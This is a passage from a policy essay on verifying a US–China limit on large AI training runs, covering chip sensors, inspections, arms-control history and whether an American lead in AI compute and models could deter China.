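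Neither country would send its best model to the other's data centre for inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster inside two layers of security. The inspecting country would supply and run the computers, while the inspected country would guard the room and control everything that left it. The cluster could take in a great deal of information but would release little more than "pass" or "fail". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both countries build and secure. Developers would record digital fingerprints of their data and code during training, which would later prove that the material they brought to the neutral site was genuine.

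Recomputation shows that the declared work is real, but not that the chips did nothing else. To detect undeclared work, sensors could measure how hard the chips worked. Monitors would then look for declared jobs that ran suspiciously slowly, or for chips that used more power than the jobs required. Fast changes in the electrical current might also reveal the type of work.

Researchers began testing this in 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used current sensors to measure an H200 during training, serving of a finished model and non-AI work. Some of the training was hidden inside declared serving. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also studies how to recognise work from the physical signals that chips give off. Amodo also describes a testbed run by a startup, Lucid Computing, on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded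 team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes failures as well as successes. This arrangement is more valuable than another successful demonstration by the people who built the device.

Small errors matter at national scale. If a country had a million chips and the sensors could account for their work only to within 3 per cent, the uncertainty would be 30,000 chips, as many as the whole reference run uses. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend external sensors for agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share.

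### Inspections

Inspectors could corroborate the other evidence by checking that chips matched their serial numbers, that nobody had opened the sensors, and that a data centre had no hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already visits nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms. Lamberth and Scharre note that the Outer Space Treaty entitles countries to visit each other's facilities on the moon, though no such visit has yet taken place.

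They would not have to visit every chip. Suppose a country has 3 million chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them, or 1 per cent. In Shavit's scheme each chip saves a fingerprint about once every ten days, so a chip that has worked on the run for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. A chip picked at random then has a 0.95 per cent chance of exposing the run. The chance that s inspected chips all miss it is:

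(1 − 0.0095)^s

This falls to 10 per cent when s is about 240. Inspecting 240 chips a month would be a modest job.

The calculation applies only after the run has passed the threshold. A fingerprint taken earlier doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have meant to stop in time. Shavit therefore chose samples large enough to catch runs that reached twice the limit, and suggested a lower trigger for monitors who wanted to intervene sooner.

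He also estimated that a worldwide system would need 232 inspectors to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting runs of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of completion. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 chip inspections per inspector a year. The world now has about twice as many chips, which would raise the number of inspectors needed, though a limit of 10^26 FLOP would lower it. His assumption that the chips save reliable fingerprints is more doubtful. Without them, an inspector can confirm that a chip is in the right building but can learn little about what it was used for last month.

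Inspectors would need satellite images, sales records or an informant to find hidden sites, because a random sample of declared chips cannot include undeclared ones. Governments would also worry about what else inspectors might learn during their visits.

### Whistle-blowers and national intelligence

Large training runs need large teams. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in the papers on three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many builders, maintenance workers and suppliers who would know that a big cluster existed.

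Under a formal programme, employees could confidentially read parts of what their employer had declared and say whether it was true. They would meet monitors regularly in person, so that a private conversation would not arouse suspicion. They could receive rewards for genuine reports, and interviews might reveal contradictions in what other employees said. The agreed questions would have to be narrow enough to protect trade secrets. Governments could start the programme with little new technology.

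Whistleblowing may work less well inside a secret state programme. A Chinese engineer who exposed one would risk far more than losing a job, and an American with a security clearance could go to prison. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years despite its enormous staff. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who know enough to report anything.

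Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's cooperation. They can recruit officials, intercept messages and break into networks, and they may discover a hidden site that inspectors had no reason to visit. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But an agency may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing a source, and the accused government can then say the accusation is made up. Intelligence is much more useful for deciding where inspectors should look than for proving a breach to a sceptical third country.

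### How long the missing parts would take

Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and deploy monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace enough of the older chips. The whole system for data centres could be ready within a few years. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only "limited" verification even after five years of such effort.

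Some of their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They suppose that developers can spread a run over many small data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. Their assumptions about politics are more optimistic. They take "serious effort" to mean that governments pay for the equipment, allow it into their data centres and agree on a neutral site. Several months is a plausible time for building a sensor, but it seems very short for producing sensors in large numbers and persuading two rival security services to install them.

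*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, likewise assumes substantial political will. It also concedes, as supporters of dominance would agree, that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserve the American lead.

Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until researchers make substantial progress, though they found plausible solutions to every problem they identified. They interviewed 18 experts, and their paper had not been formally peer reviewed. They also report that the field had received little money. Grants for one leading family of devices came to $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 140 H100 chips, and funders expected to add between $2 million and $10 million for hardware mechanisms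 in 2025. Amodo, which builds such equipment and could benefit from government support for it, reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

If the two governments signed the reference agreement this winter, they would have to check compliance using satellites, company records, spies and whatever visits they could negotiate. They would have a good chance of noticing a vast, undeclared new data centre, but a poor chance of noticing a forbidden training run inside a known data centre, among thousands of chips doing permitted work.

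### Whether chips, weights and talent are open to inspection

Dodge and Hochberg's argument that computing time, weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped has a different answer for each.

Dodge and Hochberg's case is weakest on chips and computing time. Chips have serial numbers, and large groups of them need buildings and power that outsiders can often see. They are closer to the truth about how owners use those chips. Nobody can reliably check that from outside today, and checking it from inside depends on cooperation and on equipment that exists mostly as prototypes. That could change within a few years, though Dodge and Hochberg present it as a permanent fact about AI.

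Once training has finished, counting copies of a model's weights would be hopeless, because a copy can sit on ordinary storage in any country. During training, however, the weights are spread across thousands of chips and change in a way that depends on the data and settings. Shavit's fingerprints would use that property. Checks under the reference agreement need to catch a run before training ends, so one that takes a year to produce an answer would be of little use.

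**Talent** is the hardest to inspect and cannot be usefully capped. Monitors can interview engineers, but they cannot measure what engineers know or stop better training methods from spreading. The reference agreement requires neither. It limits large training runs, a physical activity carried out by skilled people, who are also among the most likely to reveal it.

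## Why better monitoring may not bring agreement

Sensors, chip records and inspectors help only if both governments allow them. Each would have to open its most valuable data centres to a rival that might one day attack them. Evidence that a company was keeping to the limit could also show the rival what that company was building and how.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control in general. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, they argue, because a country can always prove its good behaviour by giving the other side enough access. In their model, one country could arm in secret, and the other could respond by arming or attacking. The country that might arm decides whether to admit monitors. Admitting them makes cheating easier to catch, but it may also improve the other country's chances in a war. A workable agreement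 therefore needs a level of monitoring between two limits:

floor ≤ monitoring ≤ ceiling

An arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring country learns enough about its rival's weaknesses to gain more by breaking the agreement and exploiting them. A more valuable forbidden weapon raises the minimum, and more revealing inspections lower the maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no compromise on the number of inspectors will help. Countries can avoid this problem only when their own spies and satellites already provide enough monitoring.

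Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at his Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam's life while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and so avoided the war, if inspections had not threatened the regime. That is a bold claim, since Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone, but recordings of his meetings with senior officials show them worrying about what inspections would do to the regime's security.

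A country may also want to hide how weak it is. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have revealed what the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Similarly, a government that had boasted about its data centres might not want a rival to learn that half the chips did not yet have electricity.

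Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to overturn it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states with hostile aims can still reach an agreement if monitors catch cheating at once. But both sides must also want an agreement, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts the question of whether they do ahead of the technical questions.

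### Silos, fermenters and data centres

How bad the trade-off gets depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves by whether outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one and by how widely armies and industry use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology has many uses.

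| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no working agreements |

Missiles became well suited to arms control only gradually. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, after Washington asked to inspect both and Moscow refused. By 1971 the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could tell them apart and negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the breakthrough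 that followed, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets, and both probably helped.

Biotechnology remained in the dead zone because an inspector who looked closely enough to know what a fermenter was making would also see the company's trade secrets. War on the Rocks cautions that attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention also failed for political reasons, including disputes over export controls.

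Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone, but they have in mind military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in the software. War on the Rocks places large data centres between the silo and the fermenter. Under the reference agreement, inspectors would need to check only the size of a training run, which removes much of the difficulty of determining a system's purpose. But that check could still reveal how quickly a country can bring its chips together, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

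There is little historical evidence for putting AI in either place. Only five of Vaynman and Volpe's cases fall in the dead zone, and the study leaves out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors. They extrapolate their conclusion about AI from drones, satellites and biological agents.

### How doubt can lead to more doubt

Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada and the author of the War on the Rocks article, thinks these difficulties feed one another. Under the reference agreement, his loop might run like this:

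1. Fear of spying narrows access. The United States reports how many hours its chips worked but withholds the traffic between them, which might reveal how a laboratory trains its models.
2. Narrow access leaves doubt. From the totals alone, Chinese monitors cannot tell whether two permitted jobs were really one forbidden job. Beijing withholds its own traffic data, so American monitors have the same trouble.
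3. Doubt raises the standard of proof. Opponents in Congress call the agreement unverifiable, and the administration promises to detect much smaller violations.
4. The higher standard demands more access. Washington asks to put more sensors in Chinese data centres, Beijing asks for the same in return, and both security services have more to fear than when they started.

AI could speed this up. Software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at drawing other conclusions from the same records. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with data on power use, hiring and satellite pictures. The rival could also store the records and re-examine them with the better AI of 2030. A government therefore has to guess what its rival will be able to infer years from now, and Daley expects it to assume the worst.

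There is good evidence for the individual steps. A 1951 CIA study recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though only inspections could assure Soviet compliance. In Iraq, restricted access left doubts, and the United States responded by demanding more access. But nobody has shown that the steps form a feedback loop that strengthens as monitoring improves. Daley calls it conjecture that compute monitoring could provide proof without revealing secrets against a determined state, and he assumes rather than shows that both governments would want the bargain.

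Better monitoring may have helped bring about arms agreements in the past. Coe and Vaynman suspect that most date from the second half of the twentieth century because satellites and electronic eavesdropping let countries watch each other from a distance, without permission. Better analysis of satellite pictures could help an AI agreement in the same way, but China would still have to allow a better sensor into its data centres.

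### Three inspections or seven

The failed negotiations over underground nuclear tests show how governments settle on a standard of proof. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they discussed a permanent ban. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about verification among the problems in the talks, along with domestic pressure to resume testing and the wish to look better than the other side.

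Some explosions resembled earthquakes, so inspectors would have had to visit a few suspicious sites each year. The figures below come from TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, a letter from Kennedy to Khrushchev, and an April 1963 newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past).

| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
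|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (reportedly 30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | Talks turned to a partial ban | None |

A misunderstanding made matters worse. In late 1962 the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten inspections. The Soviets believed he had offered two to four, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet negotiators kept citing the supposed offer after Kennedy corrected it.

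Even without the confusion, no seismologist could have said whether three or seven inspections a year were enough. Suppose instruments picked up 70 suspicious events a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Seven visits would give each secret test a 10 per cent chance of being inspected, and three would give it about 4 per cent. If a country carried out five secret tests, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of them would be roughly 41 per cent with seven visits and 20 per cent with three. People could still disagree about whether either chance was high enough, depending on whether they thought five secret tests would change little or be a disaster.

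Moscow objected to the inspection visits themselves. Khrushchev said that more than three would amount to spying, and he had some reason for suspicion, since the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Americans regarded promises to disarm as empty without adequate control, while the Soviets saw checks on their forces without disarmament as little different from espionage. By April 1963 the two sides were apparently only one or two inspections a year apart. But in July Khrushchev withdrew even his own offer, and the partial treaty they signed in August did not ban underground tests.

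The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied the American debate over test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that assumptions about verification made stable agreement harder. One of her examples, which Daley retells, is cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles an underground explosion by setting it off inside a very large cavity. The physics was sound, but digging such a cavity in secret and containing the blast would have been difficult. Both sides could cite real science, but opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the cheating would be and what would happen if the country got caught.

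Coe and Vaynman doubt that domestic politics is the deeper cause. They argue that if inspections carried no security risk, each government could accept whatever access the other side's most suspicious politicians demanded. That seems right for opponents who sincerely worry about cheating. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing in 1961 partly because the moratorium was delaying new weapons, and extra inspections would not have addressed that objection.

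Negotiators of a compute agreement would similarly have to decide how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Engineers could supply error rates for each sensor, but an American laboratory that opposed the limit, or a Chinese ministry that opposed foreign inspectors, could always point to a possible way to evade detection and call the whole system inadequate.

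### How a compute threshold ages

Even a threshold that satisfied everyone on the first day would lose its meaning as training became more efficient. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a result that first took C FLOP takes this much after t years:

C / g^t

If efficiency improves threefold each year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If it improves sixfold each year, the same result takes about 2.8 × 10^24. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 30,000 H100 chips running for 96 days.

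| Improvement a year | FLOP for the same result after two years | H100s needed for 96 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9,300 | 12 MW |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 4 MW |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 830 | 1 MW |

Nobody knows exactly how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had been halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their range was five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year in January 2025. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and the rate may have changed because AI systems now do much of the programming at the leading laboratories.

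Satellites may miss data centres that draw less than 10 MW. The cluster needed for the original result falls below that level after about 15 months in the slow case, which assumes threefold annual improvement, and after about nine months in the fast case, which assumes sixfold. Better chips would shorten both times.

How well an old compute threshold works depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the two governments only want warning of each other's most advanced models, it still works reasonably well, because the largest training runs will probably stay above it. But it will eventually fail if they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because developers will become able to produce that ability well below the threshold without declaring anything.

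### What a training threshold misses

A limit on training alone would not cover the abilities that developers add by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. If the agreement also covered running models, monitors would have to examine ordinary commercial services, and that would reveal far more about customers and intelligence agencies.

A limit on training also does not cover finished weights, and a group that steals or downloads them can adapt the model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

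Military data centres would probably be the hardest issue to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for nuclear weapons. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets. Coe and Vaynman consider such gaps acceptable if the agreement would otherwise be too dangerous to sign. The gaps could be more serious for AI, because a country could carry out an entire forbidden training run at an exempt military site with enough chips, whereas Iran would still have needed nuclear material from somewhere else.

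Monitoring could also miss work done in countries outside the agreement. A Chinese company might rent chips in a third country, or an American company might split a training run across several countries. The two governments could make their companies declare such work, but inspectors would need permission from the host countries, and some hosts would have their own laboratories to protect.

### Proposed remedies

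A monitoring system could be designed to reveal only whether a country is complying. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. A data centre's operator could in principle use them to prove that every run was below the limit without revealing the model, the data or the training method.

The INF Treaty on missiles used a simpler version of this idea. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. American officials later devised a sensor for a single missile factory. It could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a forbidden type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The officials knew the Soviets could still hide some violations but judged the remaining risk acceptable.

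Sensors cannot measure a training run from the outside, so a proof about it depends on accurate numbers from the chips. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which falls well short of a whole system that has to withstand a hostile intelligence service. Even a perfect proof cannot stop that service from combining the results with what its spies already know. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving full access to a neutral body that would report only whether each side complied. Both sides would have to believe that the body was impartial and that the other had not infiltrated it, and the experience in Iraq makes that harder to believe.

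The parties could lower the threshold on a schedule to account for more efficient training. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. A run of that size needs fewer than 400 H100s for 96 days, so the agreement would then cover many universities and small companies, and monitors would need access to far more buildings. A fixed schedule could also be wrong. If the parties planned for threefold improvement and the true rate was sixfold, the limit would be four times too high after two years. They could instead adjust the limit to measured progress, but the best evidence of that progress is the training methods that the leading laboratories keep secret.

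Joint technical trials could settle some arguments before politicians take fixed positions. Daley's model for these trials is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles. Laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would test what each device can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They would agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to simulate. They would publish their margins of error but keep the most useful evasion methods secret. An opponent who raised a new objection would at least have to explain why the tests had missed it.

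Such trials would not settle how to respond to a violation. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2010) made this point about abolishing nuclear weapons, arguing that even with perfect verification, somebody would still have to deter or defeat a country that chose to break the rules. Trials may not win over domestic opponents either. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, and opponents cited doubts about verification among their reasons. The treaty's monitoring network has since detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but the treaty has never entered into force.

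## How a lead in compute and models is supposed to deter

Supporters of dominance think it would let the United States avoid disputes over inspectors and standards of proof. Dodge and Hochberg want the country to keep AI technology away from its adversaries while building up American and allied industry, and they point out that this "will not involve" the adversaries' cooperation. Beijing would not have to sign anything, let foreigners into its data centres or keep its word. The strategy would also use an existing advantage, because American companies make the leading models and American and allied firms control several chokepoints.

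Those are serious attractions for a government that expects its rival to cheat. But a lead deters only if the other side notices it and changes its plans. Chinese leaders must decide that American dominance makes something they were considering no longer worth the trouble, even if they never consent to that dominance. Dodge and Hochberg accept this, writing that Washington can adopt policies meant to deter China but that the result depends on the Communist Party's own calculations.

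### From chips to restraint

Supporters seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their statements, it has five links:

1. **Withhold inputs.** Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on hardware, cloud access, software and the movement of skilled people. The US Commerce Department would have to enforce them, with help from the allies that make much of the equipment.
2. **Keep more compute.** The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promises faster permits for data centres, federal land to build them on and more electricity. Private companies would do most of the building.
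3. **Keep better models.** This is the laboratories' job. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has called for a "decisive lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.
4. **Turn the models into cyber, intelligence and military strength.** The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, ordered this in a memorandum of 9 January. The armed forces and intelligence agencies have to carry it out.
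5. **Make the rival judge aggression useless or too costly.** The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls AI essential to "reestablishing deterrence", among other goals. Only the leaders in Beijing can complete this link.

If each of the five links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance of holding (0.8^5 = 0.33). If the last link failed, the United States would still have better models and perhaps better defences, but not the deterrence that was supposed to replace a treaty.

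Official documents say much more about the early links than about the last one. The January memorandum mentions deterrence only under "Project Grant", which is to replace "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memorandum does not explain who would be pressured or what they would have to stop doing.

### Winning the race and being safe

Trump mostly talks about winning. When a reporter asked him on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said winning would help address the risks, but gave no details of the rules he might accept.

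The Action Plan compares AI to the space race and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The comparison is a little misleading, because the race to the moon had a definite end. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that no single threshold in AI gives a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. If that is right, the leader has to renew its lead every few months.

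On 23 September, hours before Xi was due to arrive in the United States, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI work, rejected calls for a slowdown. MeriTalk reports that he called it "unilateral disarmament". A pause would be unilateral if only American laboratories stopped, but Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate an agreement under which both countries would stop.

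Other supporters want a lead because they think it is the safest position to be in. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched the January strategy, he said that the United States needed military dominance in AI so that no adversary could exploit the technology, according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*. In June Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). The economics writer Noah Smith writes on his blog, Noahpinion, that he believes both countries should want strict safeguards and perhaps even limits on the pace of development, and that Beijing is much more likely to cooperate if American capabilities are comfortably ahead.

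Many officials want a lead over China both for safety and to win, and for now both aims lead to the same budget requests. If the lead became large, the two aims would call for different policies. An official who wants the lead for safety should be able to say how large it needs to be, and might give up some of it to move more cautiously or to strike a bargain with China, while one who wants to win has no obvious reason to stop extending it.

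### Which acts a lead could deter

Deterrence has to target a particular act, and the proponents have several in mind. A lead in compute and models could do much more to deter some of these acts than others.

| Act | Denial: making it fail | Punishment: making it costly | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking Taiwan | Earlier warning, better targeting of ships and aircraft | Disrupting Chinese military networks | Ships, missiles and distance matter too, and Beijing can wait |
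| A destructive cyberattack | Repairing flaws before an attacker finds them | A damaging counterattack | A few unrepaired systems may be enough |
| Spying through networks | The same repairs | Criminal charges and sanctions, which need no AI | Attempts cost almost nothing |
| Building advanced AI | Withheld chips would slow the work | Sanctions or sabotage | China is already doing it |

A simple rule shows why the first act differs so much from the next two. An attacker that weighs its options coolly goes ahead when:

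p × V > C + q × H

- **p** is the chance of success.
- **V** is what success is worth.
- **C** is the cost of trying.
- **q** is the chance of retaliation.
- **H** is the harm that retaliation would do.

Denial lowers p. Punishment raises q or H. All five are the attacker's own estimates, so an advantage it doesn't know about changes nothing.

Suppose an invasion is worth 100 to Beijing, with a cost of 40 and an expected punishment (q × H) of 20. It makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If American AI led Chinese generals to believe that their chances had fallen from 70 per cent to 50, they would not invade. Now suppose an intrusion is worth 10, with a cost of 0.1 and an expected punishment of 0.1. It makes sense at any chance above 2 per cent. Better defences might cut the success rate from 20 per cent to 3, but the hackers would still keep trying, and 100 independent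 attempts would give them a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, about four successes in thirty were apparently worth the effort.

A lead in compute and models is better suited to deterring rare, high-risk attacks than low-risk ones that can be retried after they fail. Even for Taiwan, though, it is hard to change the odds of a successful invasion with software. A better model can help find an invasion fleet sooner, but sinking the fleet still takes missiles. Chinese leaders would also plan such a war over years and might expect an American lead of a few months to be gone by the time they were ready. Much of that lead also depends on factories in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could destroy it.

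Threatening China to make it stop building advanced AI is closer to what the economist Thomas Schelling called "compellence" than to deterrence. Compellence aims to make a rival stop something it has started, and it is usually harder to achieve because the rival has to back down in public. Dodge and Hochberg mostly avoid this problem by proposing to deny China the capability instead. Their proposal resembles deterrence by denial, but that persuades a rival not to try, whereas they want to remove the means of trying. They say that China's intentions are clear but that the United States can limit its capabilities. The policy's success therefore depends on whether the controls work, and it deters only if a weaker China also decides to be more careful.

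Dodge and Hochberg's phrase "escalation dominance" comes from Cold War strategy. A country has escalation dominance when it can beat its opponent at every level of violence, so the opponent gains nothing by escalating. They think the United States can keep it only by moving as quickly as possible. But the highest level is nuclear war, and China has hundreds of warheads. Unless AI made a disarming first strike possible, which James Fearon doubts, a better model would give Washington an advantage only at the lower levels. That advantage could still discourage a limited attack, though Beijing could respond by threatening to escalate.

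### Showing a weapon without losing it

A country can test a missile to show a rival what it can do without making its other missiles less effective. Revealing a cyber weapon is riskier because the weapon often depends on a flaw that the victim can repair once it finds out. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a Windows flaw that the National Security Agency (NSA) had secretly been exploiting. Hackers published the agency's tool a month later. Many owners had still not installed the repair in May, when someone used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in British hospitals and many other places. A government that reveals a cyber weapon to make a threat therefore gives up at least part of the weapon's value, though it may still work on computers without the repair.

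Governments can make threats without naming the weapon they would use. Obama used the Moscow hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). A vague threat keeps the weapon secret, but the other leader has to guess whether it exists.

A model that finds software flaws is easier to advertise than any single flaw. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that was 27 years old and some in every major operating system and browser. The company could describe these findings without publishing instructions for most of the attacks, and a rival that repaired the known flaws would still have to worry about what the model might find next.

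Beijing seems to have believed the announcement. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm over Mythos in both Beijing and Washington prompted the discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit in May. MacCarthy writes that Chinese authorities later told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let the United States watch them. Showing a capability without using it can therefore change what a rival does. Here it brought officials to a meeting and made China more defensive, but neither is evidence that Beijing gave up an attack it would otherwise have made.

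A lead can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Smith points out that the original Mythos finished training in January and that Anthropic used it internally from February. Until the public heard about it in April, the United States had an advantage that could not deter Beijing unless Chinese intelligence had discovered it. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not released, so the real gap may be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest.

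Beijing may also believe that the United States is ahead without believing that it will stay ahead. If Beijing expects to catch up, as McGuire suggested in remarks that VOA reported, it may simply postpone what it wants to do. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, in the Communist Party's Global Times, repeats the familiar Chinese answer that China will respond to constraints by strengthening its own innovation and defences. State media would probably say that in any case, but nothing Beijing has done so far contradicts it.

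### What a better model does for attackers and defenders

In network security, a model that can find vulnerabilities in millions of lines of code helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker then needs the separate skill of turning a vulnerability into a working attack, and has to stay hidden afterwards. A defender has to test the repair, install it on every affected machine and look for intruders who are already inside.

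The NSA is using Mythos to test American military networks and to search for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. A recently departed official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament". The phrase fits this case better than it fits Stanley's, because the NSA would be giving up a tool while its rivals kept theirs.

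When the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026, it published a comparison with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Smith reproduces Z.ai's figures, which nobody had independently verified.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
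| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

If the figures are roughly right, the Chinese model was level at the skill defenders need most but well behind at building attacks. The American advantage was therefore more useful for punishment than for denial, which counts against Bessent's claim that the lead is the best defence. Anthropic says it has stronger unreleased models, so the comparison does not show the full American lead.

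A lead also gives defenders time. Suppose an American model finds a set of flaws and a Chinese model can find the same ones some months later. What matters is how many systems are still open when it does. If owners repair half of the remaining systems every h months, the share still open after m months is:

(1/2)^(m/h)

| Half the remaining systems repaired every | Still open after a 3-month lead | Still open after a 6-month lead |
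|---|---|---|
| Month | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Two months | 35% | 12.5% |
| Year | 84% | 71% |

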